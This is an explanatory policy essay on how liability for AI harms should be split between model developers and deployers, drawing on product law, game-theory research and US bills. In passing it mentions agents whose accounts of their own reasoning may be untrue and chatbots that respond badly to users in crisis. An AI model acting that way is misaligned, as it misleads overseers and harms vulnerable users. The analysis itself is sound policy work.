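| Question | Car parts | Medicines | Banking | Cloud computing |
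|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the regulator? | Carmaker; also the supplier if several carmakers use the part | Authorisation holder; manufacturer for its own factory | Bank; regulators can also examine the vendor | Customer for its own data and settings; provider where the law covers it |
| What must the supplier tell the buyer? | In Takata's case, which inflators were defective | Faults that could lead to a recall | Mostly what the contract requires | Mostly what the contract requires |
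| Who can order a recall? | NHTSA | National authorities in the EU; the FDA usually has to ask | No product recall, but regulators can order a bank to correct unsafe practices | Usually nobody; each side fixes its own part |
| What happens when the supplier fails? | Carmaker still owes the repairs | Holder needs another approved manufacturer | Bank uses its exit plan, if the plan works | Customer moves its data and software, if it can |

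### How a model differs from an airbag

Engineers can specify what an inflator must do and test whether it does, but nobody can write a full specification for a companion app, because no list could cover everything users might say and every acceptable reply. A developer can measure how often a model fails a particular test but can't certify that the model is free of defects. A licensee that accepts a test certificate as proof of safety would rely on something much weaker than a parts specification.

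The buyer can also change an AI model easily. A carmaker doesn't repack the propellant in its airbag inflators, and a generic drug manufacturer can't rewrite the brand-name warning, but a licensee can retrain a model in an afternoon. The developer's tests were then done on a different product from the one people use. The layered division of responsibility in cloud computing also fits poorly, because fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a cloud customer's settings leave the provider's machines unchanged.

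When the developer runs the model, it can make changes remotely. It could correct or withdraw a faulty model for every customer in a day, while Takata's inflators stayed in millions of cars for years. But an app company that rents a model can't be sure it will stay the same after testing, as a carmaker can with an airbag it has crash-tested.

Finally, whether a model fails can depend on how a user phrases a question. It might answer a direct question about suicide carefully but respond badly to a hint. Reed and colleagues point out that an AI agent's behaviour can also shift as it accumulates interactions. They consider comparing agents to employees, whose actions firms are already responsible for, but note that agents are less predictable and that an agent's account of its own reasoning may not be true. An investigator can take apart a burst inflator, but to examine a chatbot's failure she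 needs the conversation, the system prompt and the exact version of the model, and even then she may not get the same answer twice.

Medicines are the closest comparison. A drug can help most patients and badly harm a few, and trials before approval may miss the harm. Regulators therefore collect reports of harm for as long as the drug is on sale. A hundred similar reports can justify a warning, even though one rarely proves anything.

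### Which rules would still work for AI?

Naming one company that answers to the regulator would still help. Injured users and regulators would know which company to approach first, and the other companies could remain liable for their own mistakes. But a carmaker is usually big enough to press a supplier for changes and to survive the supplier's collapse, while many AI licensees are tiny compared with the developer. Small banks already have this problem with their vendors. A small app company can answer for a model only if it has a right to the developer's test results and warnings. If a licensee retrains the model heavily, it should answer for the changes.

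Mandatory fault reporting transfers best to AI, because it doesn't require anyone to specify correct behaviour in advance. Licensees would tell the developer about serious harm, and the developer would warn everyone else who uses the model. The drug rule has a sensible threshold for reporting, which is reasonable evidence of a serious hazard. Most reports would come too late if companies waited for proof that the model caused a death, and nobody could find the important reports if companies submitted one for every bad answer.

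A power to order recalls would work well for a model that the developer hosts. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission request that a developer withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. For licensed weights, the regulator would need to know who holds copies, much as carmakers keep records of the cars they sell. It would also need to check that each licensee had installed the correction, since Takata's recalls show that much of the work can remain unfinished after an order. If the weights are public, a regulator could still act against products that use them.

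Companies that use AI models can also borrow exit plans from other industries, but replacing a model takes more work than changing a parts supplier. A new model may respond differently to the same system prompt, so an app company should choose and test a replacement before it needs one. Escrow could give a licensee the weights if the developer went out of business, but the licensee would still need someone who knew how to retrain and monitor the model.

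## Which division of responsibility would prevent most harm?

The developer and the deployer each control safeguards that the other can't supply, so giving duties to both would probably prevent more harm than making either one responsible for everything. If one company pays for all the harm, the other has no financial reason to make the product safer, and splitting the damages doesn't always solve this. A weak safety rule for deployers alone could make products less safe. Even if both companies have duties, a small deployer may not understand the model it rents or have the money to compensate anyone it injures.

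### The cheapest preventer

*The Costs of Accidents* (1970), by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, argues that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to charge the cost of an accident to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That party will then pay for a precaution whenever it costs less than the harm it avoids.

A toymaker can add a filter for sexual content to its teddy bear without affecting anyone else, while a developer might have to restrict its model for every customer to get the same result. In that case, the toymaker can prevent the harm with less disruption. But if a model is wrong about which medicines are safe to take together, the developer can correct it once, whereas a thousand health apps would each have to find the fault and work around it.

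The argument is less helpful when both companies can reduce the same risk. A suicidal teenager is safer if the developer has trained the model to respond carefully, and safer still if the app checks her age and monitors for signs of crisis. If the law assigns responsibility only to the company that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, it may leave out a second safeguard that is also worth having.

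### Two safeguards against one harm

Suppose a companion app has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of harm over its life. The developer can halve that chance by improving the model, and the deployer can halve it by improving the app. Each improvement costs $200,000 and works equally well with or without the other.

| Safeguards | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost of safeguards | Total expected cost |
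|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $1,000,000 | Nothing | $1,000,000 |
| One | 5% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| Both | 2.5% | $250,000 | $400,000 | $650,000 |

The second safeguard prevents less harm than the first but is still worth its price, so having both is best. Whether the companies choose both depends on who pays for the harm. Assume that each company knows these figures, cares only about its own costs and can afford any damages.

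If the deployer pays for everything, it will add its own safeguard, because spending $200,000 saves it $500,000 in expected damages. The developer pays nothing either way, so it does nothing. The total cost is $700,000. If the developer pays for everything, the result is the same with the roles reversed.

Splitting the damages equally also produces only one safeguard, though it sounds fairer. If neither company has acted, either can save $250,000 of its own share by spending $200,000 on a safeguard. Once one has acted, the other would save only $125,000 by spending the same amount, so it doesn't add a second. Each company would also prefer that the other act, since the one that acts expects to pay $450,000 in total and the other only $250,000.

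No other split would give both companies a financial reason to add a safeguard either. Once one company has added a safeguard, the other saves money by adding a second only if it bears more than 80% of the damages, and they can't both bear that much.

A duty of care gives both companies enough reason to act. Suppose the law requires each company to add its safeguard, and a company that doesn't must pay for the harm. If only the developer complies, the deployer saves $200,000 but faces a 5% chance of paying $10 million, or $500,000 in expected damages. The developer faces the same choice. If neither complies and they share the damages, each still expects to pay $500,000, so complying is cheaper whatever the other company does.

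One drawback is that nobody compensates the injured person if both companies were careful. The law could fix this by keeping the duty of care on the developer and making the deployer pay for any harm that remains. The deployer would still add its safeguard, because spending $200,000 on it would avoid $250,000 in damages. The developer would still meet its duty, because otherwise it would have to pay for the harm.

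How well the duty prevents harm also depends on whether courts can discover who broke it. If injured people can prove only some of the developer's failures, the developer's expected damages fall in proportion. In this example, skipping the safeguard becomes profitable once the chance of proof drops below 40%. Rules that make companies disclose evidence can therefore prevent harm as well as help people win compensation.

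### When a contract can supply the missing safeguard

Even if the law makes the deployer pay for everything, a contract could still get the developer to add the safeguard. The safeguard would cost the developer $200,000 and reduce the deployer's expected damages by $250,000, so both companies gain if the deployer pays the developer any amount between those figures. In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued more generally that the parties can reach the efficient result whichever of them the law makes pay, if bargaining costs are low enough.

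The two companies gain only $50,000 between them from this deal, so $60,000 in legal fees would rule it out. The contract also has to name the safeguard, because no split of damages makes both safeguards worthwhile. The deployer needs a way to check that the developer has done the work, which the standard contracts don't provide.

The deployer must also expect to pay the damages. A company can't lose more than it has, so one with $2 million treats a $10 million harm as a $2 million loss. Halving a 10% chance of that loss is worth only $100,000 to it, half the price of its own safeguard. It would need more than $4 million for one safeguard to make financial sense, and more than $8 million to justify buying the developer's as well.

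Agreeing on a contract is harder still when many deployers use the same model. If the developer's safeguard would protect a hundred apps, each app company would prefer that another company pay for it. The developer could avoid this problem by improving the model first and charging everyone slightly more, but only if customers can tell that the model has become safer.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

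Safety regulation usually sets a minimum standard in advance rather than awarding damages after harm occurs. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study whose work such a standard should cover. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published the research.

The game is between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist deployer that licenses the model, adapts it and takes it to market. A regulator moves first by announcing a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The developer then decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance. The deployer sees the result and decides how much to add to each. The two companies share the revenue, which grows with both safety and performance. If either company refuses to take part, neither earns anything.

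A simpler version leaves out performance. Let *d* be the safety level the developer reaches and *S* the level of the finished product. If the companies share revenue equally and have the same costs, their profits can be written as:

- developer: ½*S* − *d*²
- deployer: ½*S* − (*S* − *d*)²

The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever safety level the developer has reached. The developer expects this and also invests 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

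Now suppose the regulator requires finished products to reach a safety level of 0.4, which this product already exceeds, and puts no duty on the developer. The developer can now invest nothing in safety, knowing that the deployer must reach 0.4 to sell the product and will still make a small profit by doing so. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.20, while safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

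| Rule | Developer's safety work | Deployer's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this version, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A strict rule for the deployer alone raises safety, but the developer does just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. With suitable rules for both, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Binding both companies helps because each wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust a promise to do so.

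Laufer and colleagues proved that in the safety-only game, some weak rule on the deployer backfires unless one company takes all the revenue. In the full game, backfiring rules exist whenever both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies negotiate their shares didn't remove the problem in nearly 50,000 simulated games. A rule on the developer alone never backfired.

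In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article for a general audience, Laufer compares a rule for deployers alone to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. Laufer concludes that it is a mistake to ask which single company is best placed to prevent harm, because a rule for one company changes what the others do.

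### What the game leaves out

The game doesn't measure the effect of any existing law, and Laufer says governments can't use it to choose between liability, audits and taxes. It also doesn't include injured people. The companies in the game invest in safety because safer products earn more, so if a market didn't reward safety at all, they would invest nothing in it and a weak rule couldn't reduce their investment.

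The game's biggest simplification is that the deployer can make up for anything the developer leaves undone. An app company can add an age check, but it can't easily correct a model's medical errors. If the developer cut back on that kind of work, a real deployer might fail to meet the standard or, worse, formally meet it with a model that was still dangerous. The game also assumes that the deployer never makes the model less safe, but experiments show that fine-tuning can. Laufer and colleagues mention this problem and leave it for later research.

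They concentrate on one developer and one deployer, so they largely leave out competition. A developer that neglected safety might lose customers to a rival, so it would be less tempted to cut back. It might also have hundreds of customers outside the regulated industry who still want a safe model. The results are therefore better evidence that weak rules for deployers can backfire than that any particular rule will backfire.

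### Duties by role or by control

BSA, the software trade association, argues that fitting duties to each company's role avoids giving companies duties they can't carry out and makes the companies best placed to find a risk responsible for dealing with it. Developers would describe how they designed and trained the model. Deployers would arrange human oversight, review the model's outputs and receive complaints.

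BSA points to privacy law, which has separate rules for companies that decide how to use personal data and companies that process it for them. But a data processor follows its customer's instructions, whereas an AI developer has usually finished training its model before a customer starts using it. The customer has to accept the developer's decisions, which it may know nothing about. A clinic with five employees can review a health assistant's answers and still miss a pattern of errors that the developer found months ago. Dividing duties by role therefore protects patients only if each company must also tell the next one what it needs to know.

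Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would look at who controlled each decision rather than at a company's title. The paper divides an AI system into five layers: the choice of what to optimise, training, deployment, the user's instructions, and continuing care after release. A court would ask which decisions each company made, whether they caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much responsibility the company should bear.

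In one of Hilbert's examples, a chatbot receives a message about a school shooting, then runs separate web searches for a map of a particular school and for local gun shops. It doesn't connect them because the company that designed the chat interface cut its memory between messages. Responsibility then shifts from the model's developer towards the interface designer, who removed the context that could have revealed the danger. To assign responsibility this way, a court would need to know who decided what the chatbot would remember, which a label such as "deployer" doesn't specify.

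Hilbert makes the case law sound more settled than it is. He describes a company in the Workday case as having been held liable, but no court has found that Workday's software discriminated, and *Garcia* ended in a settlement. Hilbert acknowledges that courts find it hard to determine each company's share when several contribute to one harm. He suggests borrowing from US law on toxic waste, under which each contributor has to pay for the clean-up unless it can prove that it owes less.

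A developer could also exploit a control-based rule by handing over the weights, because a court that considered only current control would then expect less of it. Hilbert's framework can partly address this, since releasing the weights is itself a deliberate decision with foreseeable results. But Hilbert also suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility for open models towards the companies that deploy them. A warning would cost a developer much less than a safeguard, so courts should let a warning shift responsibility only if the deployer can realistically follow it.

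### Developer first or deployer first?

Supporters of making the developer mainly responsible can point out that it has the test results, usually has the most money, and can improve thousands of products by improving one model. An injured person also wouldn't have to work out which of several small companies caused the fault.

A developer can't foresee every use of its model. It may sell an app company access for what it thinks is a homework tool, and the company may then turn that tool into a companion for lonely teenagers. If the developer paid for all the harm, the app company would also have no financial reason to check users' ages. In the first version of their work, Laufer and colleagues warn that rules for developers alone could give a "free pass" to companies that profit from risky uses.

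Still, a developer can foresee the common uses of its model even if it can't foresee every one. If it knows that hundreds of its customers build health assistants, it can test the model on medical questions. It would be fair to excuse a developer whose customer lied about its product, but not one that never asked what the customer was building.

The deployer knows its users and makes the final decision to release the product, which is an argument for making it mainly responsible. Reed and colleagues propose a moderate version of this arrangement for banks. The developers' standard contracts go further by leaving most injury claims with their customers.

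This works better for a bank than for a start-up. A bank has compliance staff and capital, and its regulator can inspect it. A three-person app company may not know how to choose a good safeguard, and may not have the $4 million that would make one financially worthwhile in the earlier example. The law could require small deployers of risky products to carry insurance, and insurers might charge companies less if they add safeguards. But insurers would need reliable data on how often such products cause harm, and companies aren't required to report most of that harm.

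### Would joint liability stop developers from licensing their models?

The EU's new product liability rules use joint liability, which lets an injured person collect full compensation from any liable company. Hilbert would also apply joint liability when nobody can separate the companies' contributions to the harm.

This rule is the best of these at getting people compensated, because the developer, rather than the injured person, bears the risk that a small deployer can't pay. It also gives the developer a reason to find out whom it is supplying. The developer's right to recover money from the deployer should make the deployer careful too, as long as the deployer has money to lose.

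A developer may respond by refusing small customers. Suppose an app company pays $50,000 a year and has almost no assets. Even with both safeguards, the expected harm in the earlier example is $250,000, or five years of fees. A developer that had to cover all of it would raise its price, require the customer to buy insurance, or turn the customer away. Some of the customers turned away would have made useful, safe products. Those that remained would mostly be large companies, which already have the most influence over developers.

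That example overstates the danger under the EU rules, where the developer is liable only if its own model was defective. Some refusals would also be desirable, since users may be better off without a companion app that can't earn enough to cover the harm it is likely to cause. A bigger problem is that a developer often can't tell careful customers from careless ones and would charge them all the same price. Developers who publish their weights would be in an even worse position, since they don't know who their users are and often collect no fee.

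A shared fund could pay when nobody else can. Hilbert describes a US compensation scheme, funded by a tax on every dose of vaccine, in which about 60% of awards come from settlements without any finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI would spare an injured user a long dispute over whether the model or the app was at fault. But a flat levy costs a careless developer no more than a careful one, so the fund would help victims without preventing much harm. It would work better as a supplement to duties of care.

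### What engineers think is their job

Even a well-designed duty will fail if the people who could carry it out think it belongs to another company. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023). Many of the engineers didn't think they had the power, ability or responsibility to answer the questions that guidelines on responsible AI tell them to consider, such as how a system might cause harm.

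Widder and Nafus attribute this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. An engineer working on one part can assume someone earlier or later in the supply chain will deal with the harm. They argue that checklists make the problem worse when they are written as if one person could see and control the entire system. They would rather have engineers start from their own position and ask what they owe to the people whose work connects with theirs.

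Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and AI companies have hired many more safety staff since 2023. But the attitudes resemble those under the equal split in the worked example, where each company hopes the other will act. They also suggest a weakness in assigning duties by role, because a company can use its list of duties as a reason to ignore everything else.

The most useful duties may therefore concern the handover between companies. The developer would have to tell the deployer how the model fails and which safeguards it assumed when testing the model. The deployer would have to tell the developer who the users are, test the finished product and report serious harm. In the case of the companion app, the developer would know that teenagers were using its model, and the app company would know how often the model had mishandled messages about suicide.

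A sensible policy would combine these duties with the liability rule that produced both safeguards. The deployer would pay injured users first, even if it had been careful, and would need insurance if it was small. The developer would pay for harm caused by its own carelessness or a defect in its model, including the deployer's share if the deployer couldn't pay. Some disputes over who caused the harm would remain, but neither company could save money by leaving safety to the other.

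### The AI LEAD Act and other proposals in Congress

The AI LEAD Act would place responsibility first on the developer. Senators Dick Durbin (D-Illinois) and Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) introduced it in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, so a developer could no longer argue that its model is only a service. An injured person could sue the developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect.

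Under the bill, a deployer would take on a developer's liability mainly if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. That rule suits a company that retrains a model and damages its safeguards. It works less well when a toymaker puts an unmodified model into a teddy bear without a filter. If the model was reasonably safe for adults, the bill might give an injured child's parents no good claim against either company, leaving them to rely on state law. Courts would also have to decide whether a system prompt or brief fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification.

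The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Other proposals from autumn 2026 also focus on developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing a duty of care for developers. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would make carelessness easier to prove, because the government could check for it without waiting for an injury and a lawsuit.

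*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that in October Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* appears to describe the same proposal, which it calls a draft.

A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable to criminal charges and civil lawsuits, but only over hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Graham reported on 1 October that the bill had been introduced. Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, which may make the bill hard to pass (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).
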